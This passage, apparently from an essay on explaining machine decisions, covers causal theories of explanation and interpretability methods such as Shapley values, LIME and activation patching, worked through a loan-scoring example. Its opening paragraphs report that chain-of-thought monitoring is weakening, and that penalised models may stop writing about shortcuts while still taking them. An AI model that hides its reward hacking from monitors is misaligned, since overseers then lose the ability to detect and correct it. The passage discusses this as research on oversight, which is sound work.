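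*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let people keep track of AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In one test, models had to solve maths problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes.

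According to the Russian business site Инк, OpenAI researchers link the loss of transparency partly to models' growing capability and partly to their design, their training and efforts to save computing power. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a recent design change that lets OpenAI's models calculate for longer before writing each piece of reasoning. Инк also reports that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one and is easier to monitor, but needs more computing power.

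Ericsson and Simon wanted people to voice their thoughts without trying to meet anyone's requirements. This is the condition that fails most clearly for models. A developer can break it, even by accident, by rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its chain of thought. If a penalty meant for taking shortcuts also falls on the written reasoning, the model can avoid that penalty by writing about shortcuts less, without taking fewer of them.

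Leaving the chain of thought out of the grading may not be enough to prevent this. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several other threats, one of which is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer. Training that changes how it writes answers can therefore change how it writes its reasoning. People have similar habits, but an experimenter can at least tell them that nobody will judge what they say.

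*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) still recommends reading chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that the opportunity to do so may be fragile. The argument doesn't require the text to be complete. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out. Duncker's rule applies here too, since a stated plan to cheat is worth acting on even though the absence of one proves little.

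A chain of thought can contain only true statements and still fail to explain a decision, because it may omit the factor that made the difference. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loans, and its chain of thought for one applicant says that the income is steady and there are no missed payments. Both statements are true, and both may have influenced the decision. If the applicant's postcode also influenced it, the chain of thought could leave that out and still contain no false statements. A reader who suspects this will learn more by changing the postcode and running the model again than by asking the model whether the postcode mattered.

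## The causal standard: what would have changed the outcome

On the causal approach, an explanation should report what the outcome depends on. For a loan decision, it should report, for example, whether a different postcode would have changed the result. In his 1992 article, Simon wrote of causal mechanisms without saying what makes a mechanism causal, but he had answered that question in 1953, in work that grew out of economic modelling.

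### Solving equations in order

Economists often describe a system by several equations that all hold at once. A single equation doesn't show which variable is the cause, because anyone can rearrange it. Simon's idea was to look at the whole set. Druzdzel and Simon (1993), in *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks*, illustrated his method with a model of road deaths. Let d be the percentage of drivers who are drunk, a the number of accidents in a week, and m the percentage of people in those accidents who die. With invented numbers, the model might be:

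d = 2

a = 10 + 5d

m = 1 + 0.1a

The method is to find the smallest group of equations with as many unknowns as equations, solve it, substitute the answers into the remaining equations, and repeat. Here the first equation gives d = 2. The second then has only one unknown and gives a = 20, and the third gives m = 3. When we solve an equation for a variable, the variables we had to substitute into it are that variable's direct causes. So drunk driving causes accidents, accidents cause deaths, and drunk driving affects the death rate only through accidents. This ordering depends only on which variables appear in which equations, not on the numbers.

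Sometimes several equations must be solved together, as when supply and demand jointly determine price and quantity. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) therefore describes the result as an ordering of clusters of variables.

For the flagpole, the equations are h = 10, θ = 45° and s = h / tan θ. The height h and the sun's angle θ come first and the shadow s last, so the pole and the sun cause the shadow. The law about light is the same whichever way we read it, so the causal direction comes from the other two equations, which represent the height and the angle as set by something outside the system.

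So one law can support different causal directions in different systems. In *Flagpoles anyone?*, the philosopher James Woodward (2022) discusses gas in a cylinder, where a single law relates pressure, volume and temperature. If the cylinder is rigid, heating the gas raises its pressure. If the cylinder has a weighted piston that is free to move, the weight fixes the pressure, and heating the gas increases its volume.

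The ordering depends on how the equations are written. Someone who wrote s = 10 instead of h = 10 would find that the shadow's length causes the pole's height. Someone could also replace the first road equation with the sum of the first and third, m − 0.1a + d = 3. The solution would still be 2, 20 and 3, but no equation could be solved before the others, so the ordering would disappear. Druzdzel and Simon therefore required that each equation describe a single mechanism and that something outside the system actually determine each variable with a fixed value. They acknowledged that no formal test can establish that either requirement is met.

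When the equations do meet these requirements, they also show what a change would do. A seat-belt law alters the equation for deaths and leaves drinking and accidents unchanged. In the rewritten set, deaths appear in two equations, so it isn't obvious which one the law would alter.

Unlike the state-transition laws of 1992, this method doesn't include time. Weinberger (2019) describes how Iwasaki and Simon later extended it to systems that are still changing, and argues that many causal models that seem to leave out time apply only at a particular timescale.

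### Salmon's processes and the chalk on the ball

Wesley Salmon thought that to explain an event is to place it among the causal processes and interactions that led to it. A moving billiard ball is a causal process because, if someone scratches it, the scratch moves with it. Its shadow isn't one, because a change made to the shadow at one point doesn't travel with it. A collision is an interaction because both balls leave it changed.

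According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Salmon regarded explanations as things in the world rather than representations of it. He also distinguished an event's causal history from the internal mechanisms that account for its nature. His theory correctly implies that a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, and not the reverse, because light travels past the pole to the ground and no process runs from the shadow back to the pole to set its height.

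Salmon's theory has more trouble with relevance. In an example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, a player's cue leaves blue chalk on the cue ball, which then knocks the eight ball into a pocket. The cue ball carries both momentum and chalk to the collision, but only the momentum explains where the eight ball went. Salmon's theory doesn't distinguish between them, because both are part of the same causal process.

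The same thing happens with computers. Erasmus and colleagues applied Salmon's terms to a network that reads mammograms, treating the operations in each layer as causal processes and the signals between layers as causal interactions. That description may well be true, but it leaves the problem of the billion-line trace, because a unit that made no difference to the diagnosis is as much a part of the process as one that determined it.

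### What counts as an intervention

Woodward made difference-making central in *Making Things Happen* (2003). In its simplest form, his proposal is that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. The claim is about what would happen if somebody intervened, so nobody has to carry out the intervention.

This makes it important to say what an intervention is. Suppose someone wants to know whether a barometer's reading (X) causes storms (Y), and plans to move the needle by hand (I). Woodward set four conditions:

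1. I causes a change in X. The hand moves the needle.
2. I takes over control of X from its usual causes. The needle stays where the hand holds it, whatever the air pressure does.
3. I affects Y only through X, if at all. Lowering the air pressure across a whole county would also move the needle, but it might bring on a storm by another route.
4. I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a route that avoids X. Someone who moves the needle only when dark clouds appear will find that storms tend to follow, but the needle won't be the reason.

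If all four hold, moving a barometer's needle doesn't change the chance of a storm, so the barometer doesn't cause storms. Shortening a flagpole changes its shadow, but changing the shadow by blocking the sunlight doesn't change the pole.

Woodward also allows "soft" interventions, which add an independent source of variation to a variable without cutting off its other causes. The sun, for example, changes the shadow's length from hour to hour while the pole stays ten metres tall, so we can work out the direction of causation without cutting the pole.

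Woodward accepts that these conditions can't explain causation to someone who has no concept of it, because they already mention causes. Testing whether one thing causes another requires some causal knowledge, but it doesn't require already knowing whether the first causes the second.

He also connects causal direction to facts that can be observed without experiments. Suppose X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Y is the square of X. Half of the Y values will then be below 0.25. If Y were the cause, it would be a strange coincidence that its values were bunched in exactly the way that makes their square roots spread evenly. Researchers have turned this idea into a statistical test. For water levels along the Rhine, where upstream levels cause downstream ones, the test gave the right direction about 75 per cent of the time.

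### Invariance and what-if questions

An explanation also needs a generalisation that still holds under at least some interventions, a property Woodward calls invariance. The shadow equation still holds if we change the height of the pole or the angle of the light, but fails if we shorten the shadow with a screen. A generalisation can be invariant over a limited range, so it needn't be a law of nature. The bank's formula qualifies because it gives the correct score when any input changes.

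Woodward (1997) argued that a good explanation shows both that an outcome was to be expected and how it would have differed under different conditions. Such an explanation therefore answers a range of what-if questions.

This standard handles several of the old counterexamples. John Jones would not have become pregnant even without birth control pills, so the pills don't explain why he didn't. A patient with paresis would not have developed it without untreated syphilis, so the syphilis helps to explain it even though it is a poor predictor of paresis. The inkwell would have stayed upright if the knee hadn't hit the desk, which is informative even if nobody can state the relevant law.

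### Four changes to one application

The refused applicant has I = 4, M = 1, P = 0 and A = 0, and a score of 8. Changing one input at a time gives the following results.

| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments (M = 0) | 12 | Approved |
| Income of 50,000 (I = 5) | 11 | Approved |
| Favoured postcode (P = 1) | 10 | Approved |
| Over 40 (A = 1) | 9 | Refused |

The postcode and the missed payment took up equal space in the trace. The table shows that changing either would have reversed the decision, even though the postcode contributed nothing to the original score. Changing age alone would not have reversed it, but age could still matter in combination with something else. For example, if the bank accepts any income figure, this applicant needs about 46,700 to reach a score of 10, while an applicant over 40 with the same record needs only about 43,300.

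Changing these entries in the application is different from making the same changes in the applicant's life. Moving to a favoured postcode might mean a new job and a lower income, which could separately affect the score and so violate the third condition. The missed payment still helps to explain the refusal, even though the applicant can't go back and make it on time.

We can also ask about changes to the program. If it deducted two points for a missed payment instead of four, the applicant would have scored 10. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, notes that "Why was I refused?" on its own covers the entire history of the decision. Asking why the program refused the loan rather than approved it narrows the question, and asking which similar applications it would approve narrows it further. But he thinks useful comparisons can also involve a different model or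 different training data, so an applicant may have good reason to ask about things that weren't on the form.

### Why refusing tenants isn't the reason

Suppose the bank refuses 95 per cent of tenants and only 20 per cent of homeowners. "This bank refuses tenants" would then correctly predict the outcome for most tenants. But the program's only inputs are income, missed payments, postcode and age. If our applicant were a homeowner and those four inputs stayed the same, the score would still be 8. Tenancy predicts the refusal because, at this bank, tenants tend to have lower incomes or more missed payments.

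The pattern is also less stable than the formula. It could break down if tenants with high incomes began to apply, just as the new flats broke the link between postcode and home ownership at the second bank.

Tenancy would be part of the explanation if a rent increase left the applicant short of money and led to the missed payment, because a homeowner might not have missed it. But the correlation between tenancy and refusals doesn't show that this happened to the applicant.

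### Which cause to mention

Three separate changes would have led to approval, and the causal standard doesn't determine which to mention. In *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) propose that the choice depends on what the listener needs to decide.

In their main example, a house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought but not how fires start. He considers four possibilities equally likely: that only the thatch was a cause, that only the drought was, that the fire needed both, or that either would have been enough. His own roof is thatched. Replacing it scores 0 in every case. Leaving it scores 1 if thatch plays no part in causing fires and −1 if it does.

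Suppose the fire needed both the thatched roof and the drought. "Because the roof was thatched" rules out the possibility that only the drought was a cause, and "because there was a drought" rules out the possibility that only the thatch was. Both statements are true and each leaves three possibilities, so they are equally informative. But the expected score for leaving the roof is −1 after Bob hears about the thatch and −1/3 after he hears about the drought.

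Harding and colleagues assume that people usually, but not always, choose the better option. In their model, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to

exp(β × expected reward),

where β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If β is 1 and Bob takes what he hears at face value, he leaves the roof alone 27 per cent of the time after hearing about the thatch and 42 per cent of the time after hearing about the drought. With no explanation at all, the figure is 38 per cent. The drought explanation is true, but it makes him slightly more likely to make a bad choice.

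Harding and colleagues measure an explanation's quality by how much it improves the listener's expected reward. Their full version also lets the listener draw conclusions from the speaker's choice of words. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl required an explanation to cite something the listener didn't already know. Harding and colleagues drop this requirement, because Bob can learn something useful from hearing that a roof is thatched even if he already knew it was.

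Speakers often don't know what decision the listener faces. For those cases, the model uses an imaginary game in which the listener picks one factor to change and wins a point whenever the change would reverse the outcome. Suppose droughts occur 80 per cent of the time and 20 per cent of roofs are thatched. If a fire needs both a drought and a thatched roof, changing the roof makes a difference whenever there is a drought, so it earns 0.8 points on average, while changing the weather earns only 0.2. If either is enough, the scores are reversed. Under the model, speakers should therefore mention the unusual cause in the first case and the usual one in the second, which matches what people do in experiments.

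In the loan example, an applicant deciding whether to take a better-paid job would benefit most from hearing about income. An auditor who suspects the bank of discriminating between neighbourhoods needs to hear about the postcode. Tenancy wouldn't qualify as an explanation, however useful someone might find it, because on this theory the speaker must cite an actual cause.

The theory assumes that the speaker wants to help. A bank might prefer to mention the missed payment, which sounds like the applicant's fault, and leave out the postcode. Its explanation would be causal and true, but chosen to suit the bank. We can use the theory to criticise that choice, but it gives us no reason to expect the bank to make a better one.

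### Is a machine-learning model a mathematical object?

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that a machine-learning model, strictly speaking, has no causes or effects, although we have so far treated the loan program as if it did. A model is a function that a training procedure has fitted to data, and a function is a mathematical object. Software in general, he argues, is an abstract specification. Many computers can run the same program, and we can say that one of them has run it wrongly, so the program can't be identical to the electrical events inside any particular computer, which do cause one another.

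Buijsman still thinks that explanations of models should answer what-if questions. He finds that a change to a model's input can meet all four of Woodward's conditions if we speak of dependence instead of causes. For example, an input can be set independently of everything else, and it affects the output only through the function.

His difficulty is with the direction of explanation, since mathematics that lets us reason from the input to the output often lets us reason back again. One proposed solution relies on the fact that an input fixes the output, while many inputs could give the same output. But Buijsman notes that some explanation tools take a desired output and find the closest input that would produce it. Given a suitable measure of closeness, there are true what-if statements in both directions.

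Buijsman therefore turns to the order in which a program runs. The computer has to execute earlier instructions first, so a later value can depend on an earlier one but not the reverse. He allows that we can rely here on the direction of causation in the computers that run the program.

This seems to concede a good deal, because direction separated explanation from mere deduction in the flagpole case, and here it comes from the physical process that Buijsman wanted to set aside. The obvious reply to him is that a deployed system is a physical process. A particular computer, rather than an abstract function, produced the loan refusal on a particular day, and it would have produced a different result if a clerk had entered a different income. On this view, Woodward's conditions apply with the word "cause" left in.

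Buijsman answers that we can learn about the model from a run only if the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly. That's correct, but cases where something goes wrong support the opposing view. Suppose an applicant's file shows no missed payments and the formula gives a score of 12, but a memory fault changes the stored score to 8 and the computer refuses the loan. The memory fault can explain this refusal, but the function can't, because it gives approval for this file. An applicant who asks why the bank refused the loan is asking about the event, and the function is relevant because the computer normally follows it.

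The dispute matters less when everything works. Both sides say that the applicant would have been approved with no missed payments, and both would find this out by running the program. Woodward's discussion of the bridges of Königsberg also suggests a way to tell which fact explains the other without deciding whether the link is causal. The arrangement of the city's seven bridges explains why nobody could cross each of them exactly once in a single walk, although the connection is mathematical. Woodward argues that the explanation runs this way because the builders' choices caused the arrangement. If the impossibility of the walk explained the arrangement too, the arrangement would have two separate explanations that mysteriously went together. Similarly, the person who fills in the form determines the input, so it makes sense to explain the score by the input and not the reverse. The philosopher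 Marc Lange objects that Woodward's account of causation doesn't rule out a second, non-causal explanation of the arrangement. Woodward concedes that his argument needs a further assumption, that causal and non-causal explanations follow similar rules.

### Explanations that no intervention provides

Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions and Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, makes a more modest claim than Buijsman. She accepts causal explanations of machine decisions but argues that they are incomplete. Her example is Nora, a competent applicant whom a hiring program rejects. A causal explanation might cite features of Nora's application. Kasirzadeh would add that the program can consider only features someone has turned into numbers, that its training minimised a particular measure of error, and that the company may have defined a good employee as one who stays for a long time.

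She is right that a list of Nora's features omits these facts, and they may matter more to Nora than anything on the list. But several of them are causes in Woodward's sense. The company could have trained the program to predict the quality of people's work instead of how long they stay, and Nora might then have got the job. An experimenter could test the effect of this change in design by training a second program. In such cases, the problem with the list is that it includes too few causes.

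Other facts really are mathematical. One of Buijsman's examples concerns three statistical definitions of fairness. Applied to loans, they require a program to approve the same share of each group, the same share of each group's good payers, and the same share of each group's bad payers. Suppose 80 per cent of group 1 and 40 per cent of group 2 would repay, and a program approves 90 per cent of good payers and 20 per cent of bad payers in both groups. Out of every 100 applicants, it approves 72 + 4 = 76 in group 1 and 36 + 12 = 48 in group 2. In general, if it approves a share g of good payers and a share b of bad payers, and a share r of the group would repay, then

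approval rate = b + (g − b)r.

If r differs between the groups, the approval rates can be equal only when g = b, which means the program approves bad payers at the same rate as good ones.

This explains why no useful program could meet all three definitions for these two groups. No intervention on the program could change that, since the result follows from arithmetic. The explanation still answers a what-if question, because if the groups had equal repayment rates, a program could meet all three definitions and still favour good payers. Woodward (2018), in *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation*, considers loosening his account so that an explanation must still answer what-if questions, but the answers needn't be about interventions. A bank that knew only how its program responded to changes in individual applications could keep adjusting the multipliers in search of a combination that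 doesn't exist.

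## Causal tests on a model's inputs and internal parts

The loan formula has only five numbers, so anyone can work out on paper what a decision depends on. With a trained network, people have to find out by experiment. They can change the application and run the network again, or they can change the numbers that pass between its layers.

### The smallest change that gets the loan

A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. To find one, a program searches altered applications for those that get the other decision and picks the one closest to the original. For the refused applicant, who is two points short, the candidates are a higher income (about 46,700 instead of 40,000), a clean payment record and a favoured postcode.

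Which of these changes is smallest depends on how we measure them. If we count income in tens of thousands, income has to change by 0.67, while either of the other inputs has to change by 1, so the explanation cites income. If we count income in thousands, it has to change by 6.7, and the missed payment and the postcode tie for the smallest change. Designers often divide each change by how much that input typically varies among applicants. The choice of unit then no longer matters, but an applicant's explanation can change when the other applicants change, even if the program stays the same.

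If the form accepts incomes only in steps of 10,000, each of the three changes is a single step. A letter that mentions only one of them is true, but the applicant may think that change is the only way to get the loan.

Some changes, such as undoing a missed payment, are also impossible. Designers can limit the search to things people can change, but this may hide what an auditor most needs to see. Someone aged 35 with an income of 30,000, no missed payments and no favoured postcode scores 9. The same person aged over 40 would have scored 10 and got the loan. A search that leaves out age will return a higher income or a new address, without showing that age affected the decision.

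Even when a change is possible, a counterfactual explanation shows only the effect of entering a different value on the form, not the effect of making that change in real life.

### Sharing out the lost points

*Shapley values* divide up the difference between an applicant's result and that of a baseline applicant. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them as a way to share a group's winnings among its members. The calculation has three steps:

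1. Start with the baseline applicant's inputs.
2. Replace them one at a time with the refused applicant's, and record how much each replacement changes the output.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of replacement, and average the changes for each input.

The baseline is someone aged 40 or younger with an income of 50,000, no missed payments and no favoured postcode. This person scores 15 and gets the loan. We can share out either the seven-point gap in the scores or the change in the decision, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0.

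| Input | Baseline | Refused applicant | Effect on score | Effect on decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50,000 | 40,000 | −3 | −1/2 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 1 | −4 | −1/2 |
| Favoured postcode | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Over 40 | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | −7 | −1 |

The order of replacement makes no difference to the score, because the formula adds up points, but it does matter for the decision. Lowering the income alone gives a score of 12, and adding the missed payment alone gives 11. Neither leads to a refusal, but both together do. Whichever comes later is therefore credited with the whole change of −1 in the decision, and each comes later in half of the 24 possible orders.

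A favoured postcode would have secured the loan, but the postcode gets zero because the baseline applicant doesn't have a favoured one either. If we give the baseline applicant a favoured postcode, their score rises to 17 and the postcode accounts for two of the nine lost points. All three differences are now needed to cause a refusal, so income, the missed payment and the postcode each get −1/3 of the decision.

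Shapley values thus measure how much each difference between the applicant and a chosen person contributed to the result. They are a poor guide to what the applicant should do next. Restoring the income to 50,000 would reverse the decision, but the applicant couldn't know that from a value of −1/2.

Software usually averages over many baseline applicants instead of using one. In *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, Watson (2021) lets the choice of baseline depend on what the person asking wants. In one of his examples, Bert and Ernie have identical medical data and both want to lower their risk of diabetes. Bert doesn't want to eat fewer carbohydrates and Ernie doesn't want to eat less fat, so they get different Shapley values.

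Correlated inputs cause a further problem. Suppose half the bank's applicants are tenants with incomes of 40,000 and the other half are homeowners with incomes of 60,000. All have one missed payment and get no points for postcode or age. The tenants score 8 and the homeowners 14, for an average of 11. The form records whether each applicant is a tenant, but the formula doesn't use that information. How much of a tenant's three-point shortfall from the average is due to being a tenant?

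One version of the method uses values drawn at random from all applicants for the inputs it hasn't yet replaced. It gives −3 to income and 0 to tenancy. Another version uses values that usually go with the inputs already replaced. Every tenant here has an income of 40,000, so replacing tenancy alone lowers the expected score to 8. This version therefore gives income and tenancy −1.5 each, even though tenancy has no effect on the program.

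By the causal standard, the version that draws values at random is right. However, it has to run the program on tenants with incomes of 60,000, and there are none among the applicants. This is harmless with a formula, but a trained network might give almost any output for people unlike those in its training data.

### A straight line near one applicant

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the outputs of a complex one. It makes many altered copies of an application, runs the complex model on each, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. The surrogate it then fits is a formula that adds up points for each input, and those points are the explanation.

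If LIME works from the loan scorer's scores, it recovers the multipliers 3, −4, 2 and 1. If it can see only approvals and refusals, the result depends on how far the copies differ from the original. Suppose we vary only the refused applicant's income and, for simplicity, give every copy equal weight:

- With incomes between 38,000 and 42,000, the program refuses every copy, so income appears not to matter.
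- With incomes of 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000, the best straight line rises by 0.5 for each extra 10,000, where 1 means approval.
- With incomes of 20,000 to 60,000 in steps of 10,000, it rises by 0.3.

Watson discusses the same instability under the heading "How Local is 'Local'?". The problem is that a straight line can't represent a sudden jump or a curve. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that it can't represent inputs whose effects depend on each other, and borrow an example about insects to show both problems. Someone who hears that a creature has six legs and four wings may think it is a bee. Three wings wouldn't change their mind, since a bee can lose a wing, but two might make them think of a fly. They would think of a spider only if the creature had eight legs and no wings. Giving each leg and each wing a fixed number of points can't reproduce these judgements.

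Mittelstadt and colleagues compare surrogates to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Within the range where a surrogate is accurate, a user can answer many what-if questions with it, but only one with a counterfactual explanation. The user has to know that range, though, and a refused applicant usually doesn't.

### Methods that disagree

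Any one of three changes would have secured the loan for the refused applicant, and one of them is a favoured postcode. The postcode's Shapley value for the score is 0 against one baseline and −2 against another. These statements are all true because the first is about what would have changed the decision, while each Shapley value measures the postcode's contribution to the score relative to a particular baseline.

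It is much harder to tell this kind of disagreement from a mistake in a trained network, because nobody has the correct explanation to compare the results with. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) propose trusting an explanation more if several methods produce it in comparable contexts. They accept that all the methods might be wrong together, so they first require each method to give consistent explanations when people apply it in different ways. LIME would fail that requirement in the income example.

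Consistency isn't enough either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reviews evidence that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's output, can still look plausible after someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain responses because they hadn't corrected for the number of statistical tests.

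All these methods also use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they would give identical explanations for the loan formula and a look-up table that makes the same decisions. To tell the two apart, we have to change something inside the model.

### Copying a value from another run

Suppose the loan program works out 3I − 4M and stores it as F, for finances. It then works out 2P + A, stores it as G, and adds F and G. The refused applicant has F = 8 and G = 0. Another applicant has an income of 20,000 and no missed payments, lives in a favoured postcode and is over 40. This person has F = 6 and G = 3, for a score of 9, so the program refuses them too.

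We can now run the program on the original applicant again, but replace G with the 3 from the other run. The score is 8 + 3 = 11, and the program approves the loan. Copying F instead gives 6 + 0 = 6, and the program refuses it. So G carries the advantage of the other applicant's postcode and age, even though the program refused both applicants in the unmodified runs. We can't do this test on the look-up table because it has no value like G to copy.

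*Activation patching* is a causal test named after the activations, or internal values, of a neural network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs: a normal one, one on an altered input that lacks the information of interest, and one that mixes the two. If inserting a value from the altered run into the normal run disrupts the behaviour, the part that holds that value was necessary for the behaviour. If a value from the normal run restores the behaviour in the altered run, that value was sufficient.

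Researchers use causal tests to look for a *circuit*, a small set of parts and connections that reproduces a behaviour without the rest of the network. One such test, patching, sets one value from outside and leaves the other causes alone, much as Woodward's definition of an intervention requires. However, patching can create combinations of values that never occur in normal use, and the network's response to them may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

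### Matching an algorithm to a network

Patching can also test a hypothesis about the whole procedure a network follows. *Causal abstraction* compares a simple algorithm with the network by making corresponding changes to both and checking that they give the same answer.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The task is to say whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm uses two intermediate variables, B₁ for whether the first pair matches and B₂ for whether the second does, and answers yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

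Here is a simplified version of their network for this task. Each object is 0 or 1, and the four objects are x₁ to x₄. The first layer computes

H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

and treats x₃ and x₄ the same way to get H₃ and H₄. If a pair matches, both of its values are 0. If not, one of them is 1. The later layers answer yes when H₁ + H₂ = H₃ + H₄.

The hypothesis is that H₁ and H₂ together play the role of B₁. We can test it with the input 0, 0, 0, 1, where the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no. The answer for the input 1, 0, 1, 1 is also no, but H₁ is 1 and H₂ is 0. Copying these two values into the run for 0, 0, 0, 1 makes both sums equal to 1, so the network now answers yes. In the algorithm, the same swap sets B₁ to "doesn't match", the same value as B₂, so the answer is also yes.

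There are 16 possible inputs and therefore 256 such tests of B₁. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them, so the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of tests on which they agree, is 100 per cent.

In trained networks, variables rarely match separate groups of units this neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this task, no groups of units corresponded to B₁ and B₂. The variables appeared only after the researchers rotated the layer's values, re-expressing them as a new set of mixtures. The function that does this is called an *alignment map*. To run a test, researchers convert the network's values with the map, swap the value of one of the new variables, and convert everything back.

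### Too many circuits

These tests are demanding, and one might expect only one explanation to survive them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) contains a tiny network that shows why this can fail. For inputs between 0 and 1, three units, a, b and c, each hold a copy of the input x, and the output is

a − b + c = x.

Setting any one unit to 0 changes the output to 0 or 2x, so every unit seems necessary. A search that deletes one unit at a time will therefore stop at once and return all three as the circuit. But a alone gives x, and so does c alone. An engineer who believes that a produces the output by itself and removes c as a spare will get an output of 0.

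Méloux, Portet and colleagues checked how common this is in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to interpret its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the units' activity. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

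They also worked in the reverse order, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network where each might be. Both algorithms passed the interchange tests perfectly, and together they could be mapped onto the network in 159 ways. Most of the resulting explanations were incompatible because they used different algorithms for the same behaviour or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

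Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of algorithm placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement.

These networks had a lot of spare capacity for such a simple task. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A large language model has to handle far more tasks, so it may have fewer explanations for each behaviour than these results suggest. But a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones still had many explanations, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

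### A map that fits almost anything

Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms to groups of units directly, without an alignment map. Using a map makes it easier still for an algorithm to pass. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can take any form, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network has room for the algorithm's variables, that no layer loses information about the input, and that each layer can still lead to any output.

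The map can do this because the network's values preserve all the information in the input. It can convert those values into new variables so that, after any swap, converting back gives values that make the network produce the output the algorithm predicts. This resembles Anderson's argument that a change to a process can make up for a change to a representation. The map, rather than the network, may be doing all of the algorithm's computation.

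Sutter and colleagues then tried this with Pythia, a family of language models. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm works out the order of the two names and picks one accordingly. With a flexible map, it perfectly matched models with random weights, and it also matched two small models that never learned the task.

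In practice, an algorithm that copies the first object scored only about 50 per cent on the task with two pairs, which Sutter and colleagues attributed to their map being too small. More importantly, a map trained on one set of names failed on sentences with different names. A method that had found the model's own procedure shouldn't fail this way, since the procedure works for any name.

Geiger and colleagues base their reply on this. They accept the theorem. They also accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map makes the two match, because the map gives people a way to control the network. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation. If we know that a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing pairs, we can predict that the child will also solve it with arrows. A map contrived for particular inputs doesn't let us predict how the network will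 handle new ones.

### Even simple maps can mislead

Another reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, whose new variables are weighted sums of the old. In the Pythia experiments, the success of linear maps followed the model's progress on the task much more closely. But a linear map can also produce a false match, as the example of the bank's tenants and homeowners shows.

Suppose the program stores a number t, which is 1 for tenants and 0 for homeowners, but never uses it. It also stores the score s. Define two new variables by a linear map:

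a = t and b = s + 6t.

A tenant with a score of 8 has a = 1 and b = 14. A homeowner with a score of 14 has a = 0 and b = 14. Copying the tenant's a into the homeowner's run and converting back gives a score of 14 − 6 = 8, so the program refuses the loan. The opposite swap gets the tenant approved. Among these applicants, the algorithm "approve homeowners and refuse tenants" passes every test, although the program never uses t.

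The swap changes the score directly, so it isn't really an intervention on tenancy. Testing the map on a tenant with an income of 60,000 and one missed payment would reveal the error, because the algorithm predicts a refusal but the program gives a score of 14. Testing it on thousands more applicants like the original ones would not reveal the error.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found matches of this kind in real language models. One involves carrying the one in addition. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so swapping in the "no carry" value from the second sum should turn 91 into 81. Such swaps worked in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

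Deleting the two dimensions that the map used barely changed the model's accuracy on two-digit sums, which fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this doesn't prove that the model makes no use of those dimensions. But the same carry signal could also change the answer by amounts other than ten, which real carrying never does. In an English language model, a similar map even made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

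### Reporting more than one explanation

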